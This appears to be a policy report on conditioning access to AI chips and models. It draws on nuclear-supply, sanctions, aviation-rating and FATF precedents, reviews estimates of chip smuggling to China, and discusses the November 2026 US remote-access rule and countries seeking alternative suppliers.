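The result for starting a weapons programme depends on how an energy programme is defined. The 0.51% represents only about four countries, and its difference from 0.20% falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth, industry or political conditions. The estimates from seven suggested that energy programmes made pursuit less likely, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero. With so few cases, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In one model, the odds of pursuit were 40% higher for countries with an energy programme, though industrial capacity mattered far more.

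Miller argues that a power programme makes a weapon technically easier to build but politically harder, because foreign suppliers visit the sites, intelligence agencies know where to look, and the country has more to lose from sanctions. US agencies missed less when a country had a power programme, which fits the idea that trade brings scrutiny, but they also raised more false alarms. Their assessments were correct only slightly more often, about 37% of the time against 33% for countries without one. A chip supplier that receives detailed reports may likewise find more apparent breaches that turn out to be innocent, and will need the notice stage to separate them from real ones.

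In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that studies of the risks of nuclear supply overlook what suppliers obtained in return. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements. Case studies show that this offer persuaded some governments to join, which made it harder for them to build a weapon later. This is the best evidence in the nuclear literature that suppliers can obtain oversight in return for access, though it covers the decision to join more directly than conduct afterwards.

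Fuhrmann and Gibbons also differ over whether suppliers applied their conditions. In the 2008 work, Fuhrmann found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian technology, while countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers mostly helped their allies and their enemies' enemies. The data cover the whole period, including the decades before suppliers tightened their rules, so this finding does not refute Gibbons. But it suggests that some of the danger in Fuhrmann's results arose because suppliers chose recipients carelessly. Some countries may also have sought civilian help because they already wanted a weapon, which would make the aid look more dangerous than it was.

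The three studies can all be partly right. Civilian help may increase a country's ability to build a bomb, conditions on that help may make it less willing to build one, and the net effect may depend on how strictly the supplier enforces the conditions. The same may be true of AI. A country that receives 100,000 chips can train better models than before, so the supplier has to learn enough, and be willing enough to act on what it learns, to outweigh that added ability.

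### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

US sanctions rarely stopped a country that had already begun a nuclear weapons programme. Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), reports that imposed sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases. A supplier might conclude that suspending access is pointless.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this count leaves out most of the successes, as Drezner's point about threats that work without being carried out would suggest. From the late 1970s, Congress wrote sanctions into law, so governments had good reason to expect them. Those that depended heavily on American trade, aid or protection decided not to start a weapons programme. The governments that went ahead had less to lose, so they were harder to stop. Miller found support for this in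 data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and in the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat to its first nuclear power stations from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that a threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Both cases fit this finding, since the programmes began before Congress made sanctions likely.

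Both also relied on the United States for their defence, so they stood to lose more than fuel. Miller calls such friendly countries easy cases for the argument. The reviewers also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group developed in the same decade as the American sanctions laws. Miller's statistical result holds when the analysis accounts for treaty membership, but that cannot fully separate the influence of American threats from that of the wider system.

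The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s but set them aside when enforcement conflicted with another interest, its need for Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller had concluded that rewards work less well than sanctions. In the same collection, Coe objects that France and Pakistan expected to receive the rewards on offer whether or not they stopped their weapons programmes, and a benefit cannot influence a recipient that expects to get it anyway. The same reasoning applies to conditional access, because a government that believes Washington needs its investment or its military bases will not fear losing its chips for failing to submit a report.

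South Africa faced sanctions over both its weapons programme and apartheid, and its leaders believed that ending the programme would not lift them, so they had little to gain by complying. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) saw a wider pattern in American policy towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. It argued that sanctions become less useful when the United States keeps punishing adversaries that have taken steps to limit their nuclear programmes. A supplier of AI technology can avoid this problem by not tying access to unrelated disputes. If it suspends chip shipments over a missing customer list, it should resume them when it receives a correct list, even if the two governments are still arguing about trade.

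The evidence on whether suppliers should act together is mixed. Miller cites research that found joint sanctions generally more effective than those of one country. Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), reports that repeated statistical tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. This may be partly because countries combine against the targets that are hardest to coerce. For AI, joint action matters most where another supplier could replace what the recipient has lost.

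### Dependence on nuclear fuel and dependence on chips

By one measure, recipients of AI technology depend more on their suppliers than recipients of nuclear technology do. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three for many steps in making advanced AI chips. But the nuclear suppliers are better organised. Miller notes that the major reactor exporters are from the United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea, which all belong to the Group. No equivalent group for AI chips includes both the United States and China, so a country suspended by the United States can turn to China, which would break no shared rule by helping.

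A reactor also needs new fuel every year or two and stops producing power without it, whereas installed chips keep working. Belfield answers that chips quickly become outdated, so a company that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying them. This argument is strong for a leading developer but weak for a ministry whose chips run a translation service. A hosted model is more like nuclear fuel because the customer needs continuous access.

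AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments may dispute the IAEA's judgements, but they helped to choose its board, and its inspectors do not work for the exporter. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the conditions on chip exports, judges whether recipients have kept them and belongs to a department that promotes American exports, so a suspended recipient can plausibly say that the decision was made for some reason other than a breach.

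### How the United States rates foreign aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed other countries' aviation regulators since 1992. Its inspectors use standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, to check whether a country has adequate laws, trained inspectors and procedures for licensing and supervising its airlines. They do not rate individual airlines. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2.

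When a country falls into Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer FAA inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines must stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The country's other airlines cannot start flying to the United States with their own aircraft and crews, though they may hire both from an airline in a Category 1 country.

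In India's case, the FAA audited the country's aviation regulator in September 2013 and discussed the problems with Indian officials in December. On 20 January 2014 India approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors, but the FAA still downgraded it from Category 1 eleven days later because the improvements were not yet in place. Indian airlines kept their American routes during the downgrade, and India returned to Category 1 in April 2015.

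| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | July 2010 | December 2010 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | 35 months |
| Israel | December 2008 | November 2012 | 47 months |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | 6 years |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years |

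These well-known cases show that countries can be restored, but they are not a full count, so they don't show how often it happens. Bangladesh was still in Category 2 fifteen years after its 2009 downgrade. The FAA also drops countries from its list if their airlines have not served the United States for several years, so a country can leave Category 2 without having fixed anything. Mexico's second downgrade shows that a quick restoration may not last.

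The long stays under a freeze suggest that it puts limited pressure on a country with few flights to the United States. A freeze works better where airlines want to grow, because they have a reason to press their own government for more inspectors. The penalty is also easy for the FAA to impose, because American airlines can take the passengers that a frozen competitor cannot carry. An American chipmaker, by contrast, loses revenue when BIS holds a shipment.

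A chip supplier could copy the FAA's freeze by letting a recipient keep and repair its existing chips while refusing to send more. Patients and businesses could continue to rely on the data centre, but the recipient could not expand it. However, the recipient could still train new models on those chips, and so do more additional harm than an airline limited to its existing flights. The supplier would therefore need the recipient to keep reporting during the freeze, just as the FAA increases its inspections.

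The international standard is harder to copy because governments have not agreed on a comparable one for reporting AI customers or testing models. India could disagree with an FAA finding, but it had accepted the underlying rules as a member of the UN agency. The FAA also publishes only a country's category and usually shares the detailed findings only with that country's regulator, so passengers aren't told what is wrong with its oversight.

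### The Financial Action Task Force's public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes assessments of countries' laws and practice and updates two public lists three times a year, but it cannot fine a country or close a bank. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" names the countries with the worst problems, and the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to them.

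A country that does badly in its assessment normally has a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it. If it goes on the grey list, it agrees to an action plan with deadlines. When it has completed the plan, assessors visit to confirm that the changes are real, and the FATF takes it off the list. Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 actions. The UAE, which now has licence-free access to American chips, was on it from March 2022 to February 2024.

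The FATF can also move in stages with its most difficult cases. In 2016 it suspended its countermeasures against Iran for a year after Iran committed to an action plan, and it kept extending the suspension while it waited for results. In February 2020, with the plan still incomplete, it fully reimposed the countermeasures. Iran remained on the black list throughout, so its commitment had brought only partial relief, and the rest depended on carrying out the plan.

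Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) were faster than others to make financing terrorism a crime in line with FATF standards. The proposed reason is that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk, which makes it harder or more expensive for a listed country to raise money. Thailand's experience is consistent with this. The FATF moved it to a more serious list in February 2012, its parliament passed two new laws a year later, and it was off the lists by June 2013.

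*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to control for. But the FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also deter investors, so some of the fall may have other causes that the controls did not capture.

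### Laws that countries pass but do not apply

Morse's main result concerns laws, which are easier to pass than to enforce. The FATF's own *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions assessed for results had only low to moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector.

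For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international standards, which require them to identify the real owner. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. Pressure may therefore have changed behaviour as well as laws in some places, while the countries that applied the pressure neglected their own firms.

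A body that rated countries on AI transparency could make the same mistake by counting reporting laws and published safety frameworks. It could instead send test customers to cloud companies to see whether they check identities, or rerun a sample of the safety tests that developers report. These checks would cost more than reading statutes, but a country could not pass them just by enacting a law that nobody applies.

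The FATF's main advantage is that many private companies enforce its judgements out of self-interest. A bank that avoids a listed country protects itself from fines and losses, and no government has to decide to give up a sale. Cloud companies, insurers and investors could use a public AI list in a similar way, by asking a listed country's developers for more evidence or charging them more. These companies never see the reports that BIS collects today, so they can't act on them.

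Chips fit this model less well. Thousands of banks can each turn away a listed country, but only a few companies sell advanced chips, and each would lose a large order by refusing. Private enforcement can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than the accounts earned, and a cloud company might similarly drop a listed country's universities. A public AI list would need to specify which customers and uses suppliers should continue to serve.

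Rival states, including the United States, China and India, also belong to the FATF and undergo the same assessments. Russia is a member too, although the FATF suspended its rights in 2023. This shared membership makes it harder to dismiss a listing as an American decision, and the published reports let other countries see the reasons for it. The network of AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would need similar acceptance before a developer's home government would enforce a pause. A body that only published findings could start with less agreement, leaving each supplier to decide whether to hold its next shipment.

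## Detecting and reducing evasion

A supplier can only respond to breaches it notices, and conditions give some recipients a reason to get the technology without the supplier's knowledge. They can do this in three main ways. They can buy prohibited chips through intermediaries, rent compute in another country, or train a model to copy the answers of one they can't obtain.

The law treats these routes differently. Diverting chips to China breaks US export law, although Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that reselling them inside China is not illegal there. Renting abroad was generally lawful until November 2026, so a Chinese company that did it avoided the controls without breaking them. Copying a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, but it is much less clear whether it breaks export law.

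Companies can also switch between evasion routes. A company that loses its rented chips may look for smuggled ones, so a supplier that watches only one route can mistake the switch for a fall in evasion.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed public estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The CNAS researchers started from cases in the press and built a model of two kinds of smuggling, in small shipments and in large ones. They ran the model many times with different guesses for each unknown, which produced a range of totals.

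CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2026 Epoch AI extended the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all AI compute in China and 3% of the world total. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China lawfully bought just over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers. Many of those were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. Measuring H20s in H100-equivalents understates how well they run models.

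Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. For the export-side estimate, it listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounted the weaker allegations, and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. Epoch AI's median guess for the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that are discovered, is 25%. At that rate, if 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, smugglers moved 600,000 in total. The total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

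On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For example, 75 sellers each moving 1,600 chips a year would move 120,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so if sellers handle 82% of the trade, the total rises to about 146,000. The median estimate through 2025 was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

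Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The brackets contain 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
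| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Zakaria projected 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took several of its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS model could affect all three. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but that their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer models.

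None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### What trade records add

Customs statistics can reveal signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since two countries' records of the same trade rarely match.

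China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain one reason for the gap in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. China records where its imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

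Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, so their price is the stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they think only AI servers could explain. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would be about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server.

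The price suggests that the servers contain AI chips, but not that the chips lacked a required licence. Some may have been licensed H200s, or cards that comply with export limits. Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts each, this would be about 750,000 recent chips, with the computing power of over 1.5 million H100s. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, although their estimate probably covers most of an additional year. Much of the evidence is private data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't check it.

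### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed allegations

The cases in Epoch AI's export-side list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of the total, and neither had been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department has indicted several employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through another company. Prosecutors allege that most of that company's orders went on to China, but the only amount they explicitly say arrived there is $510 million, for April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China.

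The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the main public sign that chips went missing, but it doesn't show where they went. Some could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

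Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that US officials suspect some of Megaspeed's chips went to China in violation of export controls. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and adds that some of those chips "may have been sent to China". These are still suspicions, and it also matters whether Chinese customers received the chips or only rented time on them, because renting was generally lawful at the time.

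The best-established cases are much smaller. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China, or 0.6% of the total in Epoch AI's list. Singapore has charged three people with fraud over server sales worth $390 million, and CNAS reports that the authorities suspected them of diversion.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government began to look closely at rented chips in the summer of 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a BIS review of how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. The rule that followed the review took effect on 19 November.

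Under the rule, a company needs a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies from China and certain other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence.

The licence requirement starts above 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore

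12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

Only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would reach the limit. A company that rented 760 H200s and ran them at 40% of full speed would need about five months to match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, and more than a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The limit therefore allows research and running models, but rules out a large training run at any one site.

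According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million figure applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. Capacity at unconnected sites apparently counts separately. Counting it separately makes sense for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but less sense for running a finished model, which a company can do across many sites. To apply the rule, BIS would need to know how the sites are connected as well as who rents them.

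Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, which BIS considers less of a threat. But a data centre can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and checking which task they are being used for is one of the hardest problems in verification.

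The rule separately requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips. The exemption for American companies there depends on monthly reports to BIS, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster interprets the rule as requiring the party that exports or transfers the chips to file these reports. The exemption is a small example of conditional access, since these companies avoid a licence review in return for regular disclosure.

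### Objections from industry and doubts about enforcement

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of past arrangements "significant but contestable". Data centres signed Chinese tenants when BIS had stated in published opinions that renting out computing was not an export. If BIS now treats some of those contracts as breaches, it may punish companies that followed its advice, and others will have less reason to rely on its promises. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main issues.

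Suppliers have reacted by doing less business than the rule allows. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and say that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

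BIS may have wanted to stop some of that business. The rest shows how a licence requirement can work like a ban while nobody knows how BIS will decide. BIS could reduce this effect by publishing what a data centre would have to disclose to get a licence.

The first doubt about enforcement is whether BIS has enough money. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual export enforcement budget of about $55 million. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. The new rule adds to the agency's work, because BIS now has to trace the owners of data centres' customers as well as the buyers of chips.

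The list of countries is another weak point. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS doesn't set out its evidence for each country or explain how it will measure success. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is the United States, from which intermediaries re-export them. They also point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If they are right about the source, licences for five other countries will miss much of the trade.

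### Copying a model from its answers

A developer that can't rent enough chips has more reason to copy someone else's model, since training on a strong model's answers takes less computing than developing the same abilities independently. Controls on chips could therefore increase copying, and better protection of models could increase demand for chips.

Copying a model is harder to measure than smuggling because the supplier still has its model and outsiders have no shipments to count. The best evidence is in the supplier's records, where it can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of requests or seem to be collecting answers to train another model. But a company testing its product may behave in much the same way, so the supplier will sometimes accuse an honest customer. Similar answers from two models are also weak evidence of copying, because both may have been trained on the same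 public text, including text written by AI.

Identity checks and stored records of use, like those in Anthropic's cyber programme, can also help limit copying. An independent examiner could inspect a sample of the records and publish only the finding. Until then, other governments have to rely on the developer's own account of how much copying occurs.

### Whether conditions cause evasion

Most of the smuggling in these estimates followed bans. The United States restricted advanced chips in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, and in April 2025 required a licence for the H20, which Chinese companies had been buying legally. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. When the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, black-market demand appeared to fall.

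This is the closest thing to an experiment in the record, and it suggests that closing a lawful route increases smuggling. But the most popular smuggled chip that spring was the much more powerful B200, which was just becoming available and would have attracted buyers anyway. There is also no comparable figure for the months before April. China soon restricted H20 imports itself, so nobody could observe how a lasting lawful supply would have affected smuggling. The episode also provides little evidence about disclosure, since the change was in whether Chinese companies could buy the chip at all.

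A lawful route should reduce evasion if its terms are acceptable, because smuggled goods are expensive. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a server costs $300,000 from the manufacturer, or $375,000 with a 25% tariff. On the black market it could cost $450,000 to $600,000. A buyer would choose the lawful server unless it thought the disclosure conditions were worse than paying another $75,000 to $225,000. By buying lawfully, it would also get a warranty and avoid the risk of losing both its money and the chips.

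Heavy disclosure requirements can make military smuggling harder to detect by discouraging ordinary businesses from buying chips lawfully. In a hypothetical case, 100 companies buy smuggled chips under a ban, of which 80 are ordinary businesses and 20 supply the armed forces. If the government opens a lawful route that requires a short customer list, perhaps 70 of the ordinary businesses will use it, leaving 30 companies smuggling. If the government also demands training records and inspections, perhaps 30 businesses will accept, leaving 70 companies smuggling. The 20 military suppliers keep smuggling in both cases, but under the heavier conditions investigators have to find them among 70 companies instead of 30.

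BIS would learn more about each business that accepted the heavier conditions, but those businesses would have the least to hide. A supplier that judged the scheme by the reports it received could conclude that nearly everyone was behaving well.

A lawful route for buying chips can also hide diversion. The alleged diversions in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both began with purchases from legitimate suppliers by companies that were supposed to keep the chips. Selling more chips lawfully to places with weak checks gives intermediaries more to divert, so the benefit of a lawful route depends on what the supplier checks after the sale.

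The January 2026 offer of H200 chips came with real disclosure conditions, so it should have been the better test of whether buyers would give up smuggling if they could buy chips legally. But too few of the chips got past China's import restrictions to tell.

### Telling the explanations apart

A rise in prosecutions doesn't prove that smuggling has risen. If investigators improve from finding 10 of 100 smuggling schemes to finding 25, recorded cases rise even though the amount of smuggling hasn't changed. One arrest can also expose years of earlier shipments. Recorded cases, prices and quantities together are better evidence of how much smuggling is happening than any one of them alone.

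| What has changed | Black-market price | Chips smuggled | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful route opens on acceptable terms | Falls | Fall | Fall after a delay |
| A lawful route closes, or its conditions become too heavy | Rises | Rise | Probably rise |
| The authorities stop more shipments | Rises | Fall | Rise at first |
| Investigators discover more past shipments | Little change | Little change | Rise |

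*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a system with Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in early November 2026. At the time, Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and cards that comply with the export limits were running short. The price could have risen because buyers who had lost their lawful options were turning to smugglers, but it could equally have risen because smugglers were finding it harder to get chips. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an estimate of how many chips were sold on the black market.

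Random checks would show what share of exported chips is missing. If inspectors picked 2,000 exported chips at random by serial number and couldn't find 40 of them, the estimated share missing worldwide would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.4% to 2.7%. That is far narrower than Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, whose upper end is more than five times its lower end. The inspectors would need access to every country where the chips were sold, and the missing chips would not necessarily be in China. But repeating the check each year would show whether diversion was growing, regardless of the number of prosecutions. The location checks that Congress is considering could provide the same information at lower cost.

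Investigators could record when each shipment took place as well as when they discovered it, so that researchers could tell new smuggling from old smuggling that had only just been found. To learn what effect the access conditions have, BIS would need to know which companies they deterred. It could count the companies that abandoned an application after seeing the questions, and ask an independent researcher to interview some of them in confidence.

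Varying the conditions of access would give the most direct evidence of whether they reduce evasion. BIS could introduce a new reporting duty at randomly chosen data centres six months before others of similar size in the same country, then compare how many chips were missing from each group. The November rule already allows a rough comparison between American-owned data centres, which get chips in return for monthly reports, and locally owned ones, which need licences, but the owners differ in other ways too. BIS will receive most of these data, and unless it publishes the totals, the countries it has labelled as high-risk will be unable to test that judgement.

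## Keeping other countries from forming separate arrangements

Instead of evading a supplier's conditions, a country that dislikes them can buy elsewhere, write its own rules or join another organisation. The supplier may then learn nothing about that country's AI systems, however good the inspectors are.

Four kinds of change would count as division. Countries could replace one supplier's chips or models with a rival's. They could adopt rules so different that a test report accepted in one group of countries is useless in another. Testing bodies could stop examining the same models or sharing their findings. Countries could also set up rival organisations.

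Buying from two suppliers is, by itself, weak evidence that a country has formed a separate arrangement, because the country can still report to both. A national AI programme that began before a condition existed can't be a response to it.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Chinese chips probably provide a small share of the world's AI compute, though the public figures allow only a rough estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of all AI compute in China, which puts the Chinese total at around 2 million at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's. ChinaTalk counts another 460,000 bought lawfully from foreign suppliers. If the two estimates are compatible, Chinese designs probably make up most of the remaining 900,000 or so, which is 4% to 5% of the world total. This figure is very uncertain because the smuggling estimate is, and it covers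 several years of production, so it is a poor guide to how fast output is growing now.

A third country's alternative to joining depends on how many of these chips China will export. Chinese companies were recently paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers and ordering millions of less powerful American cards, so they are evidently short of chips themselves. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so, but the shortage supports his claim.

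A government could gain bargaining power from an offer of Chinese chips without buying any. As the earlier worked example showed, even a modest improvement in a government's outside option makes compliance much harder to secure. A firm quote could improve that option enough to have this effect if the seller could deliver the chips in quantity.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are a more immediate alternative because anyone can download them. The best Chinese models seem to be only months behind the best American ones. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind in 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to match its strongest cyber model within 6 to 12 months. There may be no gap on some tasks. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught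 up with the best American models on cybersecurity.

A six-month gap matters more to some users than to others. In the earlier example, the best hosted model is worth 10 a year to a customer, and its conditions reduce that value by 3.

| Value of the open model compared with the best one | Outside option (O) | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Accepts, and complies if the chance of detection and punishment is at least 17% |
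| 70% | 7 | Has nothing to lose by breaking its promise |
| 95% | 9.5 | Refuses the conditions |

A team defending a bank against the newest attacks might be in the first row, and a ministry that translates documents in the last. Developers can therefore still attach demanding conditions to their strongest cyber models, but much less easily to a general chatbot. A supplier that later improves its offer also has to compete with the model the customer has already downloaded.

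Axios reports that use of Chinese open models surged around the time of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. They took several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Axios links the surge to customers trying to cut their costs, which would have happened without the order, although the timing makes it look like a response.

Open models can also strengthen a chip supplier's position. A country that downloads a Chinese model needs processors to run it, and most of the world's AI processors are American designs. Free models make those processors more useful, so although they weaken conditions on hosted models, they may make a country more willing to accept conditions on chips. This would change if China began exporting large numbers of chips to go with its models.

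### How allied governments have responded

The June order frustrated allied governments, and several have since put more effort into their own models, but it is hard to show that the order caused this. The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, and Chatham House was describing the growth of national AI programmes in April 2026, two months before the order. The order probably gave these governments more reason to do something they already favoured. A budget approved after June, or a public contract moved from an American supplier to a domestic one, would be better evidence of its effect than complaints from officials.

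The new chip licences of November 2026 have had less time to have an effect. The first visible responses came from companies, as suppliers held back servers and banks paused loans. Singapore's one visible policy decision that week was to sign the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which brought it closer to Washington. The affected countries can still try to change the rule during the comment period.

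Other allies are joining both American and non-American arrangements. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration and also the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that the United States did not sign. So far, these allies seem to be hedging against the United States rather than breaking with it.

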